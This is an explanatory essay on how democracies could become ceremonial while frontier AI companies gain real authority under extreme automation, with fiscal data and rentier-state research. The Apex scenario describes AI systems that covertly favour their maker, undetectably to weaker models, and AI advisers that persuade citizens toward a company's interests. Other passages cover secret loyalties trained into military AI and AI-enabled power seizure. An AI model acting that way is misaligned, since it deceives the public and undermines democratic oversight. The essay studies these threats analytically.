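# Corporate rule behind ceremonial governments under extreme automation

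## What it means for a government to become ceremonial

A ceremonial government keeps its legal right to make decisions but no longer controls the most important ones. The British monarchy is a small-scale example, since the king formally approves every act of Parliament but does not choose which ones to pass. Some researchers who study the political effects of artificial intelligence (AI) think that whole democracies could end up in a similar position. Elections, parliaments and courts would continue, but the companies that own the most capable AI systems would decide in practice what the law is. This hypothetical scenario assumes *extreme automation*, in which AI and robots do nearly all economically and militarily useful work more cheaply than people.

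The companies in question are *frontier AI companies*, which build the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do today. They train and run these systems on *compute*, meaning chips and data centres. Many of the newer systems are *AI agents*, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An agent told to fix a faulty program, for example, can search the code, write a correction, run the tests and try again if they fail. A company with enough compute can run a great many copies of such an agent at once, which is why writers on this subject often speak of AI "workforces".

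### Two illustrations

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, has described the scenario in two versions. The longer one appears in *Extreme power concentration* (2025), an introduction to the subject that she wrote for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. The companies in the story are fictional, and she presents it as one very stylised possibility among many.

In 2029 a US company, Apex AI, builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists. This starts an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI systems in a self-reinforcing loop and progress becomes very rapid. Competitors, some of them in China, begin their own within months. The US government fears that China will use its industrial base to overtake the United States, so it places all American AI development under Project Fortress, directed by a classified Oversight Council of officials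 and company executives. Apex uses its early lead to obtain three of the council's nine seats. It also supplies the council's security systems, data analytics and AI advisers.

By 2032 AI systems are taking over traditional jobs, unemployment is rising, and AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and makes the main decisions on military AI procurement, infrastructure and the redistribution of income. Most citizens can use only limited consumer models. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival, Paradox AI. The combined firm would have 60% of the compute behind American AI. The council's economic models predict that China will overtake the United States and that the economy will collapse if the merger fails, and the proposal is quietly dropped. The council's AI systems all run on Apex architecture and subtly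 favour Apex, in ways that less advanced models cannot detect. Citizens' own AI advisers are usually weaker versions of Apex or Paradox models, and they argue persuasively for the merger when asked about it.

By 2035 the American economy has tripled and other countries have stagnated. The two firms' AI systems draft most of the council's proposals and evaluate the options, and the firms' security protocols determine what information reaches the other members. News, government briefings and personal advice pass through systems that the executives control. The executives could by now seize the council outright, but they don't need to.

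In Hadshar's other version, from a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, the United States still votes, and there is no council or classified project. Small groups inside the parties choose the candidates, relying increasingly on biased AI systems run by large technology companies, so the chosen candidates approve of what those companies are doing. Nobody has a job. Candidates compete over state handouts, the most generous offer wins, and voters accept this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people read and believe. Hadshar described this scenario to her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, who could not see why anyone would give up voting rights that earlier generations had fought hard to win. Hadshar agreed that a country like the United States would probably not withdraw the vote. She thought democracy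 would end in spirit, though not necessarily in form.

It is very uncertain how close the world is to the level of automation that both versions require. In her 80,000 Hours profile, Hadshar cites a survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the forecast reached 50% only in 2116. These outcomes are closely related, so the 69-year gap suggests that the researchers held no firm view and that their answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded.

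### Formal and real authority

*Formal authority* is the legal right to make a decision, such as a parliament's right to pass a law. *Real authority* is effective control over the outcome, whoever holds the legal right. The English journalist Walter Bagehot made much the same distinction in *The English Constitution* (1867), which divided the constitution into "dignified" parts, which win the public's reverence, and "efficient" parts, which govern. The chief dignified part was the Crown, and the efficient part was the cabinet, which depended on the support of the House of Commons. Queen Victoria could still advise and warn her ministers, but Bagehot thought she would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses sent it to her.

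Bagehot argued that people obeyed the cabinet partly because they revered the Crown. The same could hold for company rule, since people would obey an order far more readily if it came as an act of Congress than if it came from Apex AI. Executives therefore have a reason to keep holding elections. The British case also shows that a ceremonial institution is not bad in itself. Real authority in Britain passed from a hereditary monarch to ministers whom an elected chamber could dismiss, whereas in Hadshar's story voters lose the power to dismiss the people who hold it.

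### Four tests

How could anyone tell that a government had become ceremonial, if every institution still stood? Four questions help:

1. Can the government pass a law that the leading companies oppose?
2. Can it enforce that law against them?
3. Can it tax them at a rate that they have not chosen?
4. Can it replace the services that it obtains from them?

A single defeat is weak evidence that a government has become ceremonial. Governments drop bills for many reasons, and a president who abandons a bad idea on good advice has lost no authority. The test is whether the government would prevail if it pressed on. This can be hard to judge from outside, because governments often choose not to press. The legal scholar Anu Bradford observes in *How technology is reshaping the world order* (2026) that governments hesitate to rein in technology firms because the firms have become central to economic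 growth and national security. Until a serious conflict comes, outsiders cannot tell whether such a government is unwilling to act or has become unable to.

In 2029 the government in the Apex story seems able to do all four things. It brings an entire industry under one council, an exceptionally strong use of state power over business, and Apex holds only a third of the seats. By 2032 this has changed. The president gives up on blocking a merger, which is the closest thing in the story to passing a law, because of forecasts from systems that one of the merging firms built. Nobody in the government can check those forecasts. If an independent model had confirmed them, backing down would have been ordinary prudence.

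Enforcement fails for a related reason. If Congress made it a crime to build an AI system that secretly favours its maker, investigators would need models advanced enough to find the evidence, and the companies under investigation would own the leading models.

Taxation gives a less clear result. AI companies provide most federal revenue in 2032, but this does not show who sets the tax rate. A company might willingly pay high taxes to a state that gives it what it wants. Hadshar's story includes no tax dispute that would settle the question.

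The failure is clearest where the government would have to replace a service. Before the merger, it could in principle have moved its work from Apex to Paradox. Afterwards, it would have to rebuild its security systems, analytics and advisory services with firms that share the remaining 40% of compute, and plan the move with help from Apex's own advisers.

### How the scenario differs from its neighbours

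In a military coup, someone takes control of the state by force or the threat of force. Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile includes an automated version, in which the plotters control military AI systems. They might do so through a *secret loyalty*, which is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, trained into an AI system. The Apex executives benefit from something very like a secret loyalty but never attempt a coup. The change is harder to notice and resist because no single event marks the end of the old order.

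Officials could also use AI to make themselves dictators. A head of state might insist that developers train the government's AI systems to obey him personally instead of the law, and then cancel the next election. The holder of formal authority would then gain the real authority that a ceremonial government loses to people outside the state. Hadshar points out that closer government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

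Corporate rule also differs from a takeover by AI systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes power that AI systems accumulate for themselves from power that people accumulate by using them. Corporate rule needs AI that does what its owners want, so it remains a danger even if engineers make AI perfectly obedient. Hadshar concedes that the distinction is not always clear. By 2035 the Apex executives leave drafting, evaluating options and filtering information to their AI systems, so they too may be becoming ceremonial.

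Ceremonial government is hardest to distinguish from government under ordinary lobbying. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Qureshi pointed out that big companies already have political influence, yet even the richest people in the world cannot simply decide major policies. Hadshar replied that if AI stayed at its present level, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. Political scientists use the term *state capture* for private interests shaping laws and rules for their own benefit, as distinct from evading existing rules. Such capture is common and usually partial. The officials being lobbied also need votes, tax revenue from many sources, and advice from people the lobbyists do not pay, so companies often win but also lose. A government becomes ceremonial when its officials have no other source of support and companies therefore no longer lose on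 anything important.

### Companies as rivals of states

The idea that technology companies might rival states is older than the current concern about AI. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* (2021), the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued that a handful of them had acquired a kind of sovereignty over digital space. His main evidence came from the weeks after a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. On their own initiative, Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump from their platforms, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that rioters had used. He wrote that earlier powerful companies, such as the East India Company, had worked in physical space and through governments, which stayed at least nominally in charge.

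Bremmer called a world in which such companies become the leading powers "technopolar", and treated it as one of three possible futures. In *Who runs the world?*, adapted from a later TED talk, he explained what would lead to each. If governments assert themselves in digital space and companies side with their home states, the result is a technology cold war between the United States and China. If companies refuse to take sides and keep pursuing global growth, the result is what he called a globalised digital order, in which they remain sovereign in digital space and compete with governments for influence. The technopolar order arrives only if digital space becomes the most important arena of power and governments keep losing power to the companies.

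None of the three has arrived in pure form. Bremmer's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (2025) describes a hybrid, in which a few technology firms and their leaders increasingly shape public policy in the United States, while in China the firms serve the Communist Party. Bremmer also thought that some American technology leaders who had once hoped to escape the state were now trying to capture it. In 2021 he had pictured companies ruling a territory of their own beside the state. His newer account, in which they could rule through it, is much closer to Hadshar's.

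Bremmer's best-known example is weaker than it looks. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Elon Musk's company SpaceX kept the country online with its Starlink satellites. Musk later refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships, and according to Bremmer even the Pentagon could not change his mind. Ukraine clearly could not replace the service. But in this account American officials asked Musk and did not order him, so the episode shows only that a company declined its own government's request, not that it defeated that government. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?*, a reply to the 2021 argument, objected more generally that governments can limit technology companies or break them up, while companies so far cannot do the same to governments. Bremmer himself had acknowledged that corporations exist only under laws that states make, and that servers and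 data centres stand on territory that states control.

Those powers are considerable, but officials might not know when to use them. Stix and colleagues point out that the most advanced systems exist first inside the companies that develop them, and that a company may keep its best system for internal use, above all to speed up its own research. In their example, they start from an estimate that AI software becomes three times as efficient each year, so that the same performance needs a third of the compute. If using AI to do research raised that to ninefold, software would become three times as efficient every six months, and the company would make a normal year's progress in half the time. Because the gain would come from software, there would be no surge in chip purchases to warn outsiders. Stix and colleagues assumed the ninefold rate, and they acknowledge that the public knows very little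 about how companies use their systems internally.

A company in that position might acquire capabilities associated with sovereign states, including sophisticated intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons, without the elections and constitutional limits that are supposed to restrain a democratic state. Stix and colleagues then distinguish a deliberate seizure of power from an unintentional one. In the unintentional case, governments come to depend on a company's AI for critical operations, the company comes to control the chokepoints, and its systems gradually replace democratic institutions as the place where society makes its decisions. This case leads more directly to a ceremonial government than a deliberate seizure does.

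### The steps the scenario needs

Hadshar expects the greatest danger from a combination of power grabs, economic forces and what she calls epistemic interference, meaning damage to people's ability to understand what is happening and to act together. For the particular case of company rule behind a working parliament, the path breaks down into five steps:

1. Citizens lose bargaining power, because the state and the economy no longer need their work.
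2. A few companies gain wealth and capability on a scale that rivals that of governments.
3. The companies turn their money and expertise into law.
4. Governments come to depend on company AI for advice, administration and defence, and can no longer check it or do without it.
5. Force passes into private hands, in the shape of drones, robots or offensive cyber systems that a company owns, operates or can switch off.

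The steps could overlap or come in a different order, and some versions of the scenario leave one out. In the Apex story, for instance, the companies never need an army of their own.

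## What happens when the state no longer needs its citizens' work

Modern states depend on their citizens to run the economy and public services, pay most of the taxes and, in a large war, fill the army. Citizens can also stop doing these things, or do them badly. Even a dictator therefore has some reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. An elected government has the same reason and also needs their votes.

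Several writers on AI believe that states' dependence on their citizens has protected ordinary people more than they realise. They argue that citizens have leverage because states need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that extreme automation would remove both the need and the leverage. Rulers would then answer to whoever supplied their revenue, which in this scenario means the companies that own the AI. Hardly anyone disputes that states have needed their citizens, but it is much less clear that this need gave citizens their political power, or that they would lose the power without it.

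### Two versions of the argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions working in their interest. People do this explicitly when they vote or boycott a company. They also do it implicitly, because institutions cannot run without human labour and thought, and the people who do the work bring their own judgement to it. A tax office, for instance, relies on most people paying voluntarily, and a law takes effect through officials who use discretion. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this implicit influence matters more than it seems to, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

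They then trace what AI would do to a state's taxes, security forces and law. If AI systems produce most of the output, they also generate most of the tax revenue, and the government gains less from educating people. If AI systems run the police and the army, a ruler has less reason to fear that soldiers will refuse orders. If they draft and interpret the law, citizens may need an AI system to understand the rules they live under. None of this has to be planned, because a government that kept human officials and soldiers would fall behind rivals that automated. Each government therefore has a reason to automate, even if all would rather not.

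The milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe is very close to a ceremonial government. Crime falls, public services improve and people still vote, but politicians turn to AI systems to learn which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states, companies and other powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in money, and they can threaten these organisations' hold on power by voting or revolting. The first reason is weak in a *rentier state*, which gets its revenue mainly from a concentrated source, such as oil, rather than from taxing its citizens broadly. A ruler with enough oil revenue gains little by building schools. Economists call the poor record of many such countries the resource curse, and Drago and Laine think that AI able to replace human labour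 would put every government in the same position.

A common reply is that some jobs are safe because customers will always want a person, as most parents would want a human teacher. Drago and Laine accept this but answer that the state would no longer have an economic reason to pay for the school. They also expect the curse to be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil runs out, so an oil state has a reason to develop other industries, and it still needs some people to pump, guard and administer.

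In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine expect the people who own or tax the AI to end up in charge, at least for a while, whereas Kulveit and colleagues take seriously the possibility that real authority passes to the AI systems themselves. Drago and Laine also expect most people to become poor by default, while Kulveit and colleagues think citizens could grow richer and still lose control. The most important disagreement here is over the vote. Drago and Laine treat democracy as a separate source of leverage, and probably a necessary one for escaping the curse. Kulveit and colleagues expect the vote to lose its effect, because the institutions that turn votes into policy would no longer depend on people to run them.

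The first account supplies the motive for company rule behind a working parliament, and the second explains why elections could continue regardless. Both rest on the premise that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, highlights. This is a substantial assumption, because voters losing their livelihoods would still have the vote for some years and might use it to slow the technology down.

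### A budget with half the wages

US public accounts give a sense of how far government revenue would have to shift away from taxes on work. Federal receipts were $5.40 trillion in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026, according to WAM's *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026), a news-agency report of Treasury figures. Individual income tax and social insurance contributions made up 87% of receipts in the first ten months of that year, based on figures in the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026).

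That percentage overstates the role of wages, because some income tax falls on dividends, capital gains and business profits. A better measure is the tax that employers withhold from pay, which includes income tax and payroll tax. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026) puts withheld taxes at $2,506 billion of the $3,655 billion in total receipts for October 2025 to May 2026, or 69%. That share is slightly too high, because total receipts are net of refunds and withheld taxes are not. Applying it to the whole year's receipts gives about $3.7 trillion in taxes on work.

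If wages halved and taxes on them fell in proportion, the US government would lose $1.85 trillion a year, more than it spends on Social Security, the national pension programme. Borrowing that amount would almost double the deficit, to about 12% of national income. Recently, the United States has run deficits that large only in the pandemic years of 2020 and 2021.

Suppose instead that companies make up the whole loss. They paid $381 billion in corporate income tax in fiscal 2026, according to UA.News' *US budget deficit rises to nearly $2 trillion in fiscal year 2026*. The table shows what they would have to pay if wages halved or disappeared and all other revenue stayed the same.

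| | Fiscal 2026 | Wages halve | Wages disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes withheld from pay | $3.70 trillion | $1.85 trillion | 0 |
| Corporate income tax | $0.38 trillion | $2.23 trillion | $4.08 trillion |
| All other receipts | $1.32 trillion | $1.32 trillion | $1.32 trillion |
| Corporate share of receipts | 7% | 41% | 76% |

Drago and Laine suggest watching this share. They report that oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, while corporate taxes provided 11.5% in the average OECD country in 2022. Halving wages would make the US federal government more dependent on companies than Norway is on oil, and eliminating them would make it about as dependent as Saudi Arabia is. The comparison is loose because the American figures leave out state and local taxes.

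The government could in theory replace the lost revenue by taxing company profits. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American output at around 60%, so half of all pay is worth nearly $10 trillion a year. If all of that became profit, the present federal rate of 21% would bring in about $2 trillion, enough to cover the loss. In practice, much of that profit would escape tax. Corporate tax receipts fell by 15% in fiscal 2025, and CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) attributes part of the fall to a new law that lets companies deduct more of what they invest. A company that spent its earnings on data centres could use such deductions to pay little tax for years.

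The number of taxpayers would change even more than the amount. If three companies shared the extra $1.85 trillion equally, each would pay about $620 billion, which is 11% of all federal receipts and far more than all American businesses together paid in 2026. A single worker who threatens to stop paying tax has no effect on the budget, and her employer withholds the money anyway. A company that pays 11% of the budget can threaten to move its profits abroad, postpone an investment or fight the bill in court for years, and a finance minister would have to take the threat seriously. On the other hand, with so few large taxpayers, the tax authorities would know exactly which companies to audit.

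### What the oil states show

Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of whether governments stop listening to people whose taxes they don't need. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for income and religion. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross proposed several explanations: low taxes and generous spending weaken the demand for accountable government, oil money pays for police and soldiers, and oil wealth does not bring the changes in education and work that usually accompany democracy.

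Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They pointed out that many oil states were autocracies before anyone drilled there, so researchers who compare countries may blame oil for autocracy that predates it. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from before oil production began, and tested whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such tendency in the long run and, if anything, greater reliance was associated with slightly more democracy.

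In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that oil's political effect had changed during the long period Haber and Menaldo studied. Until the 1970s, foreign companies owned most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry and began to collect the money themselves. Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data to account for this change and found that oil had made autocracies less likely to become democratic since about 1980.

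Together, these studies modestly support the analogy. Oil seems to help autocrats who already hold office, but there is little sign that it destroys established democracies. Drago and Laine themselves cite Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Norway is the best-known country to have avoided the resource curse. When it found oil in the 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with capable officials, working courts and an attentive press. It put the proceeds into a public fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per citizen. This is good evidence that strong institutions can withstand large, concentrated revenue, but not that they can withstand extreme automation, because Norwegians never stopped working. About 70%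 of state revenue still comes from other sources, and the country would come to a halt if its people went on strike.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how much people's welfare can depend on whether their ruler fears them. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared the two countries because they had similar oil and gas income per person and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt build welfare states to buy off the population, and that others mostly enrich themselves. Drago and Laine, who discuss this work at length, doubt that fear of revolt would help anyone in an automated country, where surveillance and cheap drones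 could make revolt hopeless.

Oil and AI also differ in who owns them, which the analogy tends to obscure. In a modern oil state the government usually owns the oil, so the revenue strengthens the ruler. Under company rule, private firms would own the AI and the government would have to get its share from them. Such a government would be more like an oil state of the 1950s, negotiating with a foreign company over royalties, than present-day Saudi Arabia. The studies since Ross are therefore better evidence of how a dictator might use AI revenue than of how an elected government might lose control to the companies that provide it.

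### Mass armies and the vote

States also used to need huge numbers of soldiers, and some scholars think that ordinary men won the vote partly because governments had to ask them to fight. Kulveit and colleagues rely on this idea, which they take from the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, but do not test it. Stanislav Andreski gave an earlier and more general version in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). He measured the share of a population that takes part in war, which he called the military participation ratio, and argued that societies become more equal when it is high and less equal when a few specialists can do the fighting.

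It is fairly well established that technology decides how many soldiers a state wants. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), studied the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Armies grew greatly in the nineteenth century, once railways could move and supply them, and shrank in the late twentieth, once missiles and aircraft could deliver explosives accurately from a distance. Automated weapons would continue that decline. But the study explains only the size of armies, and does not show that large armies led to wider voting rights.

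The historical record is mixed on whether states give the vote to people whose service they need. Britain gave the vote to all adult men in 1918, after millions of them had served in the First World War, and the United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds for Vietnam. But Prussia had conscription from 1814 and, until 1918, kept an electoral system that weighted votes by how much tax people paid. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without asking them to fight, while Britain's 1918 law excluded women under 30, including most of the women who had made shells for the war.

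The reverse process matters more for the scenario, and the evidence on it is partly reassuring. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and most of Western Europe followed within a few decades. None of these countries took the vote away from people whom the army no longer needed. Political rights seem to outlast the bargain that may have produced them. However, these governments still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers, and a ceremonial government would not have to take away anybody's vote.

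### The case of the pensioners

Retired people are an obvious difficulty for this argument. They do no paid work, could not usefully go on strike and would make poor soldiers, yet democratic governments treat them very well, which would make no sense if governments served only those who brought in revenue. The United States spent nearly $1.7 trillion on Social Security in fiscal 2026 and nearly $1.1 trillion on Medicare, its health insurance programme for older people, UA.News reported. The two programmes, which also cover some disabled people, made up more than a third of all federal spending.

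States support pensioners partly because pensioners have allies who work. Their children pay taxes and would otherwise have to support them, and nearly every worker expects to be old one day. According to CBO figures for fiscal 2025, payroll taxes equaled about two thirds of federal spending on Social Security and Medicare. Under extreme automation, everyone would be in the pensioners' position, without a working generation to support them.

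Even so, the pensioners show that the strongest version of the argument is wrong. They get what they want mainly by voting, which is the second of Drago and Laine's two reasons for rulers to care about people. A population living entirely on public payments could do the same, provided the government it elected could still collect the taxes to fund them. Today's pensioners don't have to worry about this, because no taxpayer is large enough to refuse. If a few companies supplied most of the revenue and could resist a tax they disliked, whoever won the election would still have to negotiate with them.

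Even a government that could fund a basic income might hesitate to do so. Drago and Laine warn that a state that taxed its AI industry to pay for one could fall behind states that let their companies reinvest. Hadshar writes in her 80,000 Hours profile that AI might also change society so fast that an election every few years would have little influence on events. She also presents the opposing argument that electorates, journalists and civil society have power now and will try hard to keep it, so ordinary regulation and redistribution may be enough.

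### How far automation has got

There is no sign yet in the American budget of AI moving national income from workers to companies on a large scale. Such a shift should raise corporate tax receipts relative to individual income and payroll tax receipts. CBO found that in the first eight months of fiscal 2026, individual income and payroll tax receipts were higher than a year earlier, while corporate income tax receipts were lower. Over the full year, income tax receipts rose by about 7%. Recent corporate tax cuts make the comparison less reliable, and totals like these can hide losses among particular groups of workers.

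Young workers have attracted the most attention. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. This may be because AI can replace knowledge from books more easily than knowledge from experience.

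Other research from the same year found much smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They found almost no effect on either, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. The Budget Lab at Yale University found no clear disruption in the American labour market as a whole. These results could all be true, because a company that stops hiring beginners does not cut anyone's pay, and people in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce. Few firms were using AI by then anyway. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, roughly one in ten reported using it in mid-2025, up from fewer than one in twenty-five in autumn 2023.

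Forecasts of full automation vary widely. Several heads of AI companies expect AI to match people at most kinds of work within a few years, though they have an interest in investors believing this. Hadshar's dates of 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Those dates mark a 50% chance, and the dates for a 10% chance were 2027 for all tasks and 2037 for all occupations. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date for all tasks at 2060, and forecasts that shift by 13 years in one year are a poor basis for planning.

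The budget example suggests that the important change may come before full automation. Washington would already draw about two fifths of its revenue from companies when wages had only halved, and most people might still have jobs.

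## Whether an AI company could outgrow a state

To replace half of America's taxes on wages, companies would need taxable profits of more than $10 trillion a year at the present 21% rate. Apple, one of the most profitable companies, earns about $130 billion. AI companies would have to grow enormously before any government depended on them in this way. Popular comparisons between technology companies and countries make the companies look much closer to that point than they are.

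### Comparing like with like

Comparing a company's revenue with a country's GDP overstates the company's size. A bakery's revenue includes what it spent on flour, while GDP counts only the value each business adds to what it buys, so that the flour is not counted twice. 80,000 Hours points out that Walmart's revenue of $680 billion equals about 0.6% of world GDP, but Walmart pays roughly three quarters of that to its suppliers, so its own contribution is closer to 0.15%. Apple's revenue of $416 billion in its 2025 fiscal year would place it next to Denmark in a ranking of countries by GDP. Subtracting the cost of making its products leaves at most $195 billion, which is less than Hungary's GDP.

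The frontier AI companies are smaller still. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. That means it added at most $7.5 billion of value in six months, a yearly rate close to the GDP of Mauritius. Revenue then reached $17 billion in the third quarter alone, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). At that pace, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, about as much as New Zealand's central government collects in tax, or 1.3% of US federal receipts.

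Anthropic looks richest when measured by its cash. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. In November it raised another $107 billion by selling shares to the public and to a group of technology companies, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The total would fund the US federal government for about 12 days. Anthropic has also committed to spending almost four times that total, nearly $900 billion, on computing.

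The most misleading comparison is between market value and GDP. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, they valued the company at about $2 trillion, more than the yearly output of all but about a dozen countries. By the close, the price had fallen from $111.50 to just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The company lost about $260 billion of market value in an afternoon, although output had not fallen. Market value is what investors will pay for all of a company's future profits, and their estimates can differ enormously. A month earlier, the research firm New Constructs had put Anthropic's worth at $150 billion (Business Today, *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*).

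A high market value still helps a company, because it lets the company raise a lot of money by selling a small stake. Anthropic sold about 5% of itself to the public for $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### The growth arithmetic

An AI company's present size would matter little if its revenue kept multiplying. In late September 2026, press reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue, usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve, at about $70 billion. The Financial Times soon reported that the figure in the company's own documents was close to $50 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. One anonymous source explained the difference by saying that the higher figure included gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships, while Business Today reported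 that investors had applied a 70% growth rate to an old figure of $40 billion.

The table shows how many years a company would need to match US federal receipts of $5.4 trillion from either starting point.

| Revenue growth each year | From $70 billion | From $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.7 years | 11.5 years |
| 100% (doubling) | 6.3 years | 6.8 years |
| 200% (tripling) | 4.0 years | 4.3 years |

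Starting from the mistaken figure, OpenAI would draw level in early 2033 if its revenue doubled every year, and in autumn 2030 if it tripled. Correcting the figure delays these dates by only four to six months. If revenue grew by 50% a year instead of doubling, OpenAI would draw level almost five years later, so the date depends mostly on how long rapid growth lasts.

Recent results do not settle the question. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly three times that of a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*). Its annualised revenue then stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, and quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Anthropic grew by more than 140% in the second quarter and 47% in the third.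 Even the lower rate would more than quadruple its revenue in a year, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had also returned to an operating loss.

Demand could run out long before 2030. Anthropic's prospectus valued the work of the world's knowledge workers at about $40 trillion a year, Mint reported. Revenue of $5.4 trillion would be more than an eighth of that sum. Customers replace workers with AI mainly because it costs less, so the revenue from an automated job is usually well below the wage. Competition lowers that revenue further, and OpenAI has already been cutting prices aggressively to win back customers.

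Electricity and chips are a harder limit. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 55 cents on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. At that ratio, revenue of $5.4 trillion would require $3 trillion of compute a year. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over five years for 4.5 gigawatts of computing capacity. At that price, $3 trillion a year would buy about 225 gigawatts, almost half of average US electricity consumption. More efficient models and chips would reduce the power needed, but power stations and chip factories take years to build.

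The government would also tax the company's profits, so government revenue would rise with the company's. Equal revenue would not mean equal power, because a government can make people pay, whereas a company must keep persuading its customers and spend much of what they pay on serving them.

### Outgrowing the world

Some researchers have considered a far more extreme possibility, in which one country or company comes to produce nearly everything. Tom Davidson examined it in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay that he calls speculative and tentative. The basic mathematics is simple. Suppose that a leader's output is A and grows at a rate g each year, while everyone else together produces B and grows at a rate h. After t years, the leader's share of the total is

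share = 1 / (1 + (B/A) × ((1 + h)/(1 + g))^t)

If g stays larger than h, the last term shrinks towards zero and the share approaches one. A company that began with 0.1% of world output and grew by 50% a year, while everyone else grew by 3%, would produce half of world output after 18 years and 99% after 31. A smaller starting share would only delay this result. In practice, companies and countries rarely keep such an advantage for even a decade, because growth usually slows as they get larger.

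Davidson thinks that AI could reverse this pattern. If machines can do all the work, an economy can spend its output on more machines, which produce more output, which pays for still more machines. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. He represents this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

in which Y₀ is an economy's starting output and k determines how strongly size increases growth. Imagine two isolated economies, one twice as large as the other, that start by growing at 4% and 2% a year. The larger one begins with 67% of their combined output. It has 86% after 20 years and 96% after 24. In year 25 the equation gives it infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period, before energy or materials run short. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

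Even if the argument about growth is right, a leading country could outgrow the others only under several conditions. Countries that trade with one another grow as a single bloc, so the leader needs more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, although Davidson finds it plausible that a lead in AI could take it past half. The leader must also be willing to lose some trade, which would be costly because no country can make advanced chips alone. Finally, it must stop everyone else from copying its technology.

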